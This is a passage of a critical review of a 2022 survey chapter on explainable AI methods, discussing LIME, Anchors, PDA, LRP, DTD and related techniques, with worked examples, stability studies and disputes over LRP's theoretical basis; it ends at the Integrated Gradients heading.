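# The Survey Chapter "Explainable AI Methods – A Brief Overview" (Holzinger, Saranti, Molnar, Biecek and Samek, 2022)

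## What the chapter covers and how it arranges its methods

*Explainable AI Methods* (2022) surveys 17 methods that show people why a machine learning model gave a certain output. Research on such methods is called explainable AI, or xAI. Andreas Holzinger, Anna Saranti, Christoph Molnar, Przemyslaw Biecek and Wojciech Samek wrote the 26-page survey as a chapter of an open-access book, for readers who have a model and need a way to explain it.

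### Black boxes and explanations

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Suppose a bank trains one on past loans to estimate an applicant's chance of repayment from their income, debts and years in their current job. If the model is a short formula, a loan officer can follow the calculation. If it is a neural network with millions of weights, nobody can. The bank may also keep the model's workings secret. People call a model a black box if it is too complex to follow or if its workings are secret. The line between black-box and readable models is not sharp. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) put the threshold at which a model becomes difficult to analyse as low as ten parameters.

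Suppose the model gives one applicant a 45% chance of repaying, the average over all applicants is 70%, and the bank refuses anyone below 60%. An explanation can split the gap of 25 percentage points among the input variables: high debts subtract 20, a short time in the job subtracts 10, and a good income adds 5. These three numbers are attributions, and the 70% average is the baseline. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the output to change, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with 4,000 euros less debt. Both explanations are local, because they concern one prediction. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many applicants, such as how much debt matters in general.

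An analyst can often work such things out by submitting applications and reading the scores. She can change an entry (a perturbation) and see how the score changes, or fit a simple surrogate model that approximates the complicated one for applicants similar to this one. Methods that need only inputs and outputs are called model-agnostic, while others need the network's weights and internal activations.

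This matters to the applicant too. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) argues that someone refused a loan because of a stand-in for skin colour should be able to recognise the unfair treatment. That requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the model actually computed. A believable explanation about debts does harm if the score really depended on the postcode.

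### Where the chapter came from

The survey appeared in *xxAI* (Holzinger, Goebel et al., 2022), a book that grew out of a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on 18 July 2020. Holzinger and Samek were among the book's six editors. The workshop's organisers proposed to explain models other than neural network classifiers, to produce explanations other than heatmaps (coloured overlays that mark the important parts of an image), and to use explanations to improve models (ICML, *XXAI*). Springer published the book on 17 April 2022, with the survey directly after the editorial as groundwork for the more specialised chapters. Fraunhofer HHI (2022), the Berlin institute where Samek heads the AI department, presented the book as a step beyond a 2019 overview of the field that had been downloaded over 300,000 times.

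Part of the survey's content comes from a seminar on xAI that Holzinger had taught at Graz University of Technology since 2015, which may be why the entries are short and self-contained. The abstract says the chapter is for beginners, "especially application engineers and data scientists". The introduction adds students, as well as developers of new methods, who are meant to note the shortcomings of existing ones. The stated aim is to help readers "select the best possible method".

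The introduction also wrongly credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with coining the term "explainable AI". It cites Gunning and Aha (2019), *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, an article on a programme that DARPA had formulated in 2015. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) had already used both "Explainable AI" and the abbreviation XAI in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. They had built a feature for Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game, that let the player click on a simulated soldier after a mission and ask what its platoon was doing and why. They in turn credited older systems, including Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s that explained its diagnoses to doctors. DARPA made the term popular, as Schwalbe and Finzel (2022) report in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.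 By the time of DARPA's programme, the object of explanation had changed from tasks and rules that people wrote by hand to models that learn from data.

### Seventeen entries in a row

The body of the chapter lists the methods one after another without grouping them. Nearly every entry has an "Idea" section, a link to code on GitHub, and a "Discussion" section that mixes uses, merits and drawbacks. The entry on causal models instead has a "Description" and no code. The table follows the chapter's order. The chapter does not always state whether a method is local or global, so some values in the last column are inferred from how the method works.

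| Method | What it needs | Data it suits | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | Tables, text, images | Local |
| Anchors | Outputs | Tables, text; images in principle | Local |
| GraphLIME | Outputs, features of neighbouring nodes | Graphs (classifying nodes) | Local |
| LRP (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation) | Internals | Images, text, brain signals and others | Local |
| DTD (Deep Taylor Decomposition) | Internals | Mainly images | Local |
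| PDA (Prediction Difference Analysis) | Outputs, a way to simulate a missing feature | Images, including brain scans | Local |
| TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) | Internals, example images of a concept | Images | Global |
| XGNN | Outputs, rules for valid graphs | Graphs (classifying whole graphs) | Global |
| SHAP | Outputs, background data | Mainly tables | Local; results can be pooled |
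| ASV (Asymmetric Shapley Values) | Outputs, causal graph | Tables | Local |
| Break-Down | Outputs | Tables | Local |
| Shapley Flow | Outputs, causal graph, reference case | Tables with few variables | Local |
| Textual Explanations of Visual Models | Training of a sentence generator, image descriptions | Images | Local |
| Integrated Gradients | Internals (gradients), baseline | Images, text | Local |
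| Causal Models | Causal model of the task environment | Agents that learn by trial and error | Local |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Outputs, by the chapter's account | Images | Local |
| X-NeSyL | Control of training, experts' knowledge graph | Images | Local, during training |

Fifteen of the 17 methods explain single predictions or decisions. The other two are designed to explain how a model behaves overall, one for image classifiers and one for networks that process graphs. According to the SHAP entry, SHAP attributions can also be combined to describe a model's overall behavior.

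The chapter has no formal taxonomy, but it labels some methods in passing. It describes LIME as "surrogate-based", LRP and DTD as "propagation-based", TCAV as "concept-based", and Meaningful Perturbations as "perturbation-based". PDA also works by perturbation, but it has no such label and appears ten places earlier. The closest thing to a group is the four consecutive methods from SHAP to Shapley Flow, which share an introduction and some notation. The sections below use three groups that do not come from the chapter: methods that work from inputs and outputs, methods that use a network's internals or its training, and methods that divide a prediction among variables by adding them in some order.

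The chapter uses two charts in place of an overview. One plots the number of GitHub stars that nine code repositories collected between 2016 and 2022. Users star a repository to bookmark it, so the chart measures how popular the software is, not how good its explanations are. One of the nine, AIX360, has no entry in the chapter.

The other chart is a timeline from 2015 to 2021 that shows only ten of the 17 methods. Its caption is the closest the survey comes to a thesis. It says that early methods worked from the model itself or from sample data, and later ones used "more and more information" about how the variables are related. ASV (2020) and Shapley Flow (2021) fit this well because both need a graph of which variable causes which. GraphLIME and XGNN fit less well because they use graphs as input data, not as information about how variables are related, such as that age affects income.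 Causal Models and X-NeSyL would have supported the thesis, but they are among the seven methods missing from the timeline. The trend is a reasonable reading of the list, but it isn't much evidence about the field because the list is short and the authors chose what to include.

### What a taxonomy would have added

Speith's review, which appeared two months after the chapter, gives an explicit scheme. He merged the taxonomies from eleven papers, published from 2019 to 2021, that contain or discuss them. The resulting taxonomy classifies each method by stage (built into the model or applied after training), whether it is model-agnostic, whether it is local or global, how it extracts its information, what it produces, and the format in which people receive the result. LIME is classified as a local, model-agnostic method that is applied after training, works by perturbation, and produces a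 surrogate model that highlights important features. A data scientist who can see only a model's outputs could use one of these criteria to rule out half the methods in the field, whereas with the chapter she has to read all 17 entries.

A flat list does at least spare beginners the inconsistencies between taxonomies. Speith found LIME under "surrogate model" in one paper, "explanation by simplification" in another and "feature importance" in a third. No two of the papers he reviewed classified TCAV the same way, and the same was true of counterfactual explanations. One paper classified Integrated Gradients as gradient-based, and another classified it as a perturbation method.

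*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still sorts methods by the usual dimensions of scope, dependence on the model, type of explanation and timing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies only attribution methods, but in more detail. It groups them into four families and includes a table that compares them on the formal properties researchers use to characterise them.

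### What the list leaves out

The chapter does not mention Grad-CAM, its most conspicuous omission. This 2017 method uses the gradients of a class score to weight the feature maps of a late layer in an image network, producing a coarse heatmap of the regions that influenced the score. Schwalbe and Finzel name it alongside LIME and LRP among the most prominent methods for deep learning.

Counterfactual explanations have no entry either, but they come up in three places. The SHAP entry recommends them for readers who need an explanation with few variables. The entry on causal models describes an agent that answers "why not?" questions by comparing the consequences of the action it took with those of one it did not take. The outlook returns to them as "what-if" questions. A counterfactual may well be the most useful answer for the refused loan applicant, but the chapter does not explain how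 to compute one for a loan model.

Holzinger and colleagues deliberately make a third omission, leaving out gradient-based sensitivity analysis (measuring how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each input) and occlusion (covering parts of the input and observing the output). In a footnote, they acknowledge that both are older than LIME and LRP but exclude them because of "various disadvantages", referring the reader to two other papers, both co-authored by Samek, for details. This is too little explanation for a survey aimed at beginners, who will meet these techniques in any software package. The omission also obscures how later methods built on them, since Integrated Gradients corrects a fault of plain gradients and Meaningful Perturbations refines occlusion.

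Samek co-wrote the original papers on LRP and DTD, and Biecek developed Break-Down and the DALEX software that contains it. The chapter declares no conflict of interest, and it is normal for experts to write about their own work, but the entries differ in tone, and I would read the ones on these three methods as written by advocates. The chapter describes LRP as "trustworthy and robust", based on a comparison that Samek co-wrote, and mentions one drawback. Its short discussion of Break-Down includes no drawbacks and mostly covers a weakness of SHAP and similar methods.

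### Measuring explanations

The chapter points readers who want a more neutral test to Quantus (also co-written by Samek), a toolbox for evaluating explanations of neural networks. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups of measures. Besides faithfulness, discussed earlier, they cover robustness (whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly), localisation (whether the attributions fall on the right part of the image) and complexity (how many variables the explanation spreads over). Randomisation measures test whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model, as it should, and axiomatic measures test formal properties.

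Researchers have kept adding measures to the Quantus collection, so Holzinger and colleagues went too far in calling it "exhaustive". One addition, from *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), compares an explanation's score with that of its reverse. None of the chapter's 17 entries includes a Quantus score.

Scores would not have settled the choice anyway. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks 17 explanation methods on many such measures, and the rankings differ widely from one measure to another. In one set of results, occlusion, which the chapter dismisses in a footnote, ranks from 2nd to 16th on eleven measures meant to measure faithfulness. Integrated Gradients ranks first on two measures of robustness and between 11th and 13th on the other four.

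### The outlook and a later argument

On the chapter's closing page, Holzinger and colleagues say they expect new methods to capture causal dependencies, so that an explanation would show what causes an outcome and not merely what correlates with it. They want researchers to measure explanations by the causal understanding a user gains from them, "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction". They also call for interfaces that let an expert ask a model "what-if" questions.

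Biecek and Samek, two of the chapter's five authors, have since moved some way from its premise. They divide the field into explanations for the people a model affects, which they call BLUE, and explanations for the people who build and test it, which they call RED. A bank customer, for example, wants to know where a decision came from and whether to accept it, while a developer wants to find the cases where the model goes wrong. They argue that the field has served BLUE at the expense of RED, and that explanations should serve above all to question models, by exposing bugs or extracting new knowledge from models that work well. They base the first claim on a reading of highly cited reviews from the previous year, without a systematic count, and concede that companies may be keeping good debugging methods to themselves.

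The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to need no explanation. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to explanations that make a doubtful model seem legitimate, and that developers should probe every model, including simple ones. This seems right, but it does not help a customer whose bank has already chosen a black-box model.

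Their paper also rejects the search for a single best method, because methods answer slightly different questions. One may still suit a given context better than another. They want analysts to combine several methods and add that "no closed catalog of explanations will suffice" for examining a model in depth. They also do not accept user studies as the ultimate test of a method, whereas the 2022 outlook had made the user's understanding and satisfaction the measure of quality.

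## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

Most methods in this section need little more than a model's inputs and outputs. They turn the model's responses to perturbed inputs into a readable explanation, such as a list of weights, a rule or a heatmap.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a surrogate model near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave the procedure:

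1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels (superpixels), and make several thousand copies with random parts missing.
2. Query the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Pick a small number of parts with Lasso, a regression technique that discards weak variables, and fit a weighted linear model to them.
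5. Read the coefficients. A positive one means that the part raised the score for the class in question.

In one test of LIME, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that for one post it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned the quirks of the collection, which could not be detected from its accuracy.

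A model with a single variable is enough to show how the method can fail. Take f(x) = x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3. Sampling the points 0.5, 1 and 1.5 gives outputs of 0.125, 1 and 3.375, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 3.25. Sampling −1, 1 and 3 gives −1, 1 and 27, and a slope of 7. (For points at a distance h on either side of 1, the slope is 3 + h².)

Holzinger and colleagues warn that a LIME explanation is only as good as the surrogate's fit. The line with slope 7 accounts for 80% of the variation in the three outputs, which many analysts would accept as a decent fit, yet it predicts 9 at x = 1, where the model's output is 1.

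They also warn that random sampling can produce different explanations for the same input. A run that drew only 1 and 1.5 would give a slope of 4.75, while one that drew only 0.5 and 1 would give 1.75. Taking more samples reduces this variation but requires more queries. Computing an explanation has become much faster. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network, while Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, needed 4.4 seconds for a later version of Inception on a data-centre GPU.

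The chapter does not mention the choice of width, which is at least as important. If the sample contains all five points from the example, the weighted line has a slope of 3.25 with σ = 0.5, because the two distant points have almost no weight, and a slope of about 6.5 with σ = 2. Sampling more points only gives a more precise estimate of the slope for the chosen width. The narrowest width is not always best either. A decision tree's output is a series of flat steps, so a tiny neighbourhood will usually give a slope of zero.

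Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. If a model classifies sepia-toned photos as "retro", no list of superpixels can explain that classification. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### How much LIME's explanations vary

LIME's inventors described it as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight. Others soon doubted this, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed to several sources of uncertainty in fitting the surrogate.

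In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much LIME's explanations of scanned invoices, budgets and forms vary between runs. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same image, changing only the random samples, and compared how the runs ranked the regions of the page. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was the same every time, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Quickshift and SLIC are standard algorithms for making superpixels.

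| Division of the page | Rank correlation between runs | Share of variation the surrogate explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Dividing a page into many regions leaves more coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples, so the ranking needs more samples to become stable. Telnoff and colleagues also left out the step that limits the explanation to a few parts, which probably hurt the finer divisions most. The SLIC row shows that a surrogate can produce fairly stable rankings while explaining only 22% of the variation in the model's output.

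How the images were divided also determined whether LIME exposed a known fault. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that gives away their category. In a check of 60 images, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 images and had an average rank of about 39 in the other ten, so an auditor using SLIC would mostly have missed it.

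LIME is more stable on ordinary photographs. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 images ten times with the default settings and compared the rankings of the ten superpixels with the largest weights. Their measure of agreement averaged 0.889, equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.88. For tabular data, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets to see how far down the list the order of the variables stayed reliable. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the variables, generally did better than LIME, and on two of the datasets it did better for every input.

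In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024), 24 people rated the output of 20 explanation methods for image models and tended to prefer methods such as LIME and SHAP. This gives some reason to expect users to accept LIME's explanations, but it is weak evidence that running LIME again on the same input would produce the same explanation.

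### Anchors

A LIME coefficient doesn't indicate where it stops applying. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" helps to make the review positive, and a reader might wrongly assume it does the same in "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaced the weights with rules, such as "if a text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts a positive review". For a model of loan defaults, one rule was that the model predicts a bad loan if the credit score is 649 or less.

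Precision and coverage describe such a rule. Suppose the analyst generates 1,000 variations of an applicant, the rule covers 200 of them, and the model puts 190 of those 200 in the same class as the applicant. The rule's precision is 190/200 = 0.95, and its coverage is 200/1,000 = 0.20. The inventors required a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that met this threshold, preferred those with higher coverage.

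Holzinger and colleagues write that the classification within an anchor stays the same however much the other variables change. This is too strong, since ten of the 200 applicants in the example fall into the other class. The wording in the original paper is "(almost) always the same". Holzinger and colleagues also suggest using coverage to measure how faithful the rule is to the model, but precision is a better measure of this, because a rule with no conditions would have full coverage without explaining anything.

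The search starts from that empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, the algorithm compares several candidate rules and focuses its queries on those that most need to be told apart. It also needs strong evidence that the best candidate meets the threshold. A result of 190 out of 200 would not be enough, because the true precision could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.92 and 0.98, so the algorithm would keep sampling. This is why anchors require so many calls to the model, one of the drawbacks given in the chapter.

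The entry's other warnings are also sound. The analyst has to tune the precision threshold, the number of partial rules the search keeps at each step, and how it generates variations. Inputs near the decision boundary tend to need long rules with little coverage. For an applicant who scores 61%, just above the bank's cut-off, almost any change could reverse the decision, so the rule has to fix many variables and will apply to few other people.

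Unbalanced classes cause the opposite problem, because the search can stop at an empty rule. If the model approves 96% of the generated applicants, the empty rule already has a precision of 0.96 for any approved applicant. Holzinger and colleagues suggest generating a more balanced set of variations.

When the search works, the result is easy to check. One model predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, and one of its anchors began with "Male, black". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions.

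### Prediction Difference Analysis

Prediction Difference Analysis (PDA) measures how much a prediction changes when one feature is unknown. Few models accept a blank, and retraining a large network without each feature in turn would take far too long. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, instead filled the gap with a range of possible values and averaged the model's predictions. They then compared the odds of the class with and without the feature, a formula that the chapter leaves out:

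weight of evidence = log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the probability with the feature and q is the average probability without it. If removing a feature lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, and the weight of evidence is log₂(9/1.5), or about 2.58 bits. A smaller fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.9, gives a larger weight, about 3.46 bits, because the odds drop from 99 to 9. A negative value means the feature was evidence against the class. For a photo that a network correctly labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face was evidence for that label and parts of its body were evidence against it, probably because the network associated the white plumage with its second choice, a white wolf.

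The result depends on what replaces the hidden feature. The older version of the method drew replacements from all the feature's values in the data, regardless of the rest of the input. Zintgraf and colleagues drew replacement patches that fit the surrounding pixels, which gave heatmaps more tightly focused on the object. But with this change, a feature scores high only if its value cannot be predicted well from the rest of the input. If a loan model uses both monthly and yearly income, for example, hiding one and filling it in from the other changes nothing, so both score zero even though the model depends on them.

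Holzinger and colleagues name no limitations of PDA. They could have mentioned this blind spot and also the computing time, which the original paper reports as 20, 30 or 70 minutes per image on average, depending on the network. The method slides a 10 × 10 pixel window across the image and queries the model ten times at each position, which adds up to more than 460,000 queries for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Hardware has improved since 2017, but PDA still needs hundreds of times as many queries as LIME, which usually uses about a thousand.

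### Meaningful Perturbations

Covering an image one window at a time also misses combinations of regions that matter only together. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the whole region at once. Their method learns a mask m with a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel, and minimises

λ · Σ(1 − m) + score of the class for the masked image

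The first term penalises deletion, and the second falls as the model stops recognising the object. Together they favour the smallest deletion that most reduces recognition. "Deleting" can mean replacing pixels with a constant colour, adding noise or blurring them. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. The training pictures for that class apparently contained more spoons than jars.

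According to Holzinger and colleagues, the method relies solely on the model's reaction to changed inputs and works directly on any machine learning model. Fong and Vedaldi also call it model-agnostic, but they find the mask by gradient descent, which requires computing the gradient of the class score through the network. A decision tree has no useful gradient, and a model queried through a bank's website does not return one. An analyst could estimate the gradient by changing each mask value slightly and querying the model again, but with Fong and Vedaldi's mask of 28 × 28 values and 300 steps, that would take over 235,000 queries. As published, the method therefore suits neural networks whose internals the analyst can access. Even for these networks, it takes far more computation than LRP, which needs roughly one backward pass.

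### Inputs the model has never seen

All four methods so far judge a model by its response to altered inputs, many of which look nothing like the training data. An image with grey patches may get a low score because the important part is missing, or because the patches themselves disrupt the network's prediction. Fong and Vedaldi saw this problem in their first masks. One added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another, which should have deleted a pole, put sharp artefacts in the sky. Both lowered the score without showing which parts of an image the network normally relies on. They reduced the problem by preferring blur, shifting the mask slightly at random and forcing it to be smooth.

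The chapter raises the problem under Meaningful Perturbations but not under LIME or PDA, where it applies just as well. As a remedy, it cites a 2020 proposal by Agarwal and Nguyen to fill the gaps with a plausible background painted by a generative model. Lindl and colleagues rebuilt this remedy for LIME and measured how far the altered images were from real ones, using a standard distance where lower is better. Filling the gaps with the mean colour, as LIME does, scored 30.5. The rebuilt remedy did worse, at 56.5, but a newer model of this kind scored 6.7, so the idea itself was good.

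A realistic fill can restore the object it was meant to remove. In one picture, slivers of three rose hips were left at the edge of the gap, and the newer model painted the rose hips back in. Widening the gap by a few pixels solved this. The resulting explanations scored somewhat better than standard LIME's on a test of whether they picked out the decisive part of the image, but they took nearly three times as long to produce, and repeated runs agreed slightly less (0.852 against 0.889).

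### Graph networks and game-playing agents

Three entries in the chapter adapt these ideas to more specialised models. Two concern graph neural networks, which work on data made up of nodes and links, such as accounts and the payments between them.

GraphLIME explains why such a network put a node in a certain class. It collects the features and predictions for nodes within a few links of that node, then selects the features on which the predictions depend most. Unlike LIME, it does not assume a straight-line relationship between features and predictions. For a model like x², the best-fitting line for x = −1, 0 and 1 is flat, even though the output depends entirely on x. Holzinger and colleagues report that GraphLIME's developers compared it with GNNExplainer, an earlier method, on three tasks: spotting useless features, judging whether a prediction deserves trust, and picking the better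 of two classifiers. GraphLIME performed much better on the last two and needed much less computation. These results come from the developers' own tests, which included only one other method designed for graphs. GraphLIME also ignores the links themselves, so an analyst could use it to learn that an account's age mattered but not that a ring of payments did.

XGNN can show such structures, but for the model as a whole. Starting from a single node or a small graph, a program adds nodes and links step by step. It earns a reward when the network responds more strongly to the graph and a penalty when the graph breaks the rules of the field, such as those of chemistry. The result is a typical graph for a class. This helps most with datasets too large for anyone to read explanations one by one. Holzinger and colleagues call XGNN the only method that explains graph networks at the level of the whole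 model, but that claim dates from early 2022 and may no longer hold. They also make the fair criticism that the graph the network responds to most strongly need not contain everything the network uses, and that there is often no correct answer to check it against.

The causal models of Madumal and colleagues explain agents that learn by trial and error. The method learns which events in the agent's environment cause which others. To answer "why did you do that?", it traces the chain from the action to the reward. To answer "why didn't you do something else?", it reports only where the other action's chain differs. Holzinger and colleagues see this as one of the first steps from correlation to causal explanation. But the chain describes an action's consequences in the environment, so it matches the agent's own computation only if the agent chose the action for those consequences.

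They also object that the tests were very small, with a state space of 9 and an action space of 4. They do not specify whether the 9 counts situations or the variables that describe a situation. Nine yes-or-no variables would allow 512 situations, which is still tiny next to the problems that current agents face.

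## Explaining a neural network from its internals or through training

An analyst with access to a neural network's internals can explain a prediction without thousands of queries. She can trace the calculation backwards from the output (LRP and DTD), collect gradients along a path (Integrated Gradients), or search the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for a concept such as "stripes" (TCAV). Two more entries in the chapter cover methods that need extra training.

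### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

LRP takes the network's score for a class, such as "cat", as the total relevance. It divides this total among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then divides each neuron's share in the same way, and so on down to the pixels. No relevance may appear or vanish on the way, so the sum is the same in every layer:

sum over the inputs = … = sum over any hidden layer = f(x)

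Holzinger and colleagues liken this to the conservation of energy.

A single neuron is enough to show how much the conservation rule leaves open. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. With inputs (1, 2) and weights (3, −1), the output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. The basic LRP rule gives each input its share of that sum:

Rᵢ = R · xᵢwᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖ

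The relevances are 3 and −2. Another common rule, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions and gives 1 and 0. Both pairs sum to 1, so we cannot tell from conservation alone which explanation is right. The pair 3 and −2 better reflects how the neuron behaves, because raising the second input from 2 to 3 would switch the neuron off. The z⁺ rule gives that input a relevance of 0, which suggests that it does not matter.

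LRP takes little computation and has proved useful in practice. Researchers have clustered large sets of LRP heatmaps to find "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Others have used the relevance of internal neurons to decide which parts of a network to remove. According to the chapter, however, LRP's rules may need to be carefully adapted for new kinds of network.

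### Deep Taylor Decomposition

DTD offers a mathematical justification for such rules. It chooses a root point, an input at which the neuron's output falls to zero, and credits each input with its part of the rise from there to the actual output. For an active ReLU neuron and a root point x̃, the relevance is

Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The neuron in the example has infinitely many root points, because its output reaches zero wherever the second input is three times the first.

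| Root point | How to choose it | Relevance of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Set both inputs to zero (basic rule) | 3 and −2 |
| (0.7, 2.1) | Take the nearest root point (w² rule) | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| (2/3, 2) | Lower only inputs with positive weights (z⁺ rule) | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 3) | Change only the second input | 0 and 1 |

In the last row, the second input gets all the credit despite its negative weight, because the neuron is active only when that input is below 3. Every row satisfies the formula and the conservation rule.

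In a deep network, DTD repeats this step layer by layer. To do so, it assumes that a neuron's relevance is roughly its activation multiplied by a constant.

The chapter's timeline describes LRP as "based on Deep Taylor Decomposition" (DTD), but LRP appeared first, in 2015. DTD followed as a preprint later that year and as a journal article in 2017. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) gives the correct order, stating that DTD "later justified" LRP.

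### The dispute over LRP's theory

According to Holzinger and colleagues, DTD gives the LRP rules "a clear theoretical foundation" that purely heuristic methods lack. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) quotes the chapter's praise of LRP and disputes it. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, DTD reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root. This is close to a much simpler method whose instability DTD was meant to avoid. If the root points move with the input, their movement can be chosen to justify any explanation.

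They also checked whether DTD meets its own mathematical assumptions. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and the Taylor step is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same region. In a three-layer network with random weights, all four rules they tested put some root points outside the input's region.

A rule can work even if its derivation is unsound, so the heatmaps it produces matter more. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to three well-known image networks, using the z⁺ rule in all but the first layer. For each picture, the heatmaps for the three most likely classes and for a random set of ten others were "almost identical". To fix this, they subtracted a heatmap for "non-zebra" from the one for "zebra", which leaves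 the pixels that distinguish the class.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) had traced the problem to the z⁺ rule's positive shares, which blend together over many layers. Suppose one class sends all its relevance to the left of two neurons and another sends it all to the right. If every neuron passes 60% of its relevance to its own side and 40% to the other, the left/right split after one layer is 60/40 for the first class and 40/60 for the second. After three layers, the splits are 50.4/49.6 and 49.6/50.4. The heatmap then barely depends on the class and can stay the same even if someone randomises the network's last layer.

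LRP researchers have given several replies. Arras and colleagues suggest that the blending may dominate only in networks with very many layers, and report that it did no visible harm in their 12-layer network. They also argue that heatmaps for different classes look similar because an image classifier processes a picture in much the same way for every class until the final layer. That could account for the similarity, but not for a heatmap surviving when the final layer is scrambled. A 2020 paper that Samek co-wrote gives a more practical reply, which is to combine rules, using z⁺ in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output. Sixt and Landgraf accept that the heatmaps then change with the class, but object that the later convolutional layers still have almost no influence, except to brighten or darken the heatmap on a coarse grid.

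The chapter's entries on LRP and DTD mention none of this, although two of the critical papers had already been published. A beginner who follows the chapter's advice would not learn that the choice of rule can determine whether she can answer her question with the heatmap.

### The CLEVR-XAI test

The chapter cites CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, to support its claim that LRP is robust. The benchmark pairs computer-generated pictures of simple objects on a grey surface with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Simple questions like this one are about a single object, so the researchers know which part of the picture a good heatmap should highlight. They made 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones that can involve several objects. The network they explained answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

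Their main measures were the share of all relevance that falls on the target object ("mass") and the share of the object's area that the top-ranked pixels cover ("rank"). For the second measure, they took as many top pixels as the object has. These are average results for simple questions that the network got right:

| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
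| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP and Integrated Gradients both avoided the background, but LRP was better at singling out the right object. It was also better on the complex questions, with a mass of 0.82 against 0.67 for Integrated Gradients under the strictest definition of the target.

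Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method on the benchmark and reported only the best-scoring one. They acknowledge that ordinary users have no such measure for tuning a method. The best LRP variant used the z⁺ rule in all hidden layers. The basic rule, with a small constant added for stability, did very poorly when used throughout the network. The results therefore support only one configuration of LRP on one type of network, which is too narrow to justify the chapter's word "robust".

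Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment and made 1,000 sets of heatmaps with the z⁺ rule. The heatmap moved to other objects when they changed the question, but it did not visibly change when they kept the question and asked for the evidence for a wrong answer. The network mixes the question into its calculation before the final layers, so the heatmap can highlight the cyan sphere without reflecting why the network answered "metal" instead of "rubber". CLEVR-XAI cannot detect this fault because it scores only the position of the relevance.

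Choosing LRP's rules remains a weak point. *EVO-LRP* (2025), by Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, notes that users still commonly rely on rules of thumb. It instead uses a search algorithm to tune the LRP rules' settings for faithfulness, stability or concentration. On an image network, the tuned version beat a basic LRP rule on all three measures. Tuning makes the choice less arbitrary, but the result depends on how good the measures are, and measures of faithfulness often disagree.

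### Integrated Gradients

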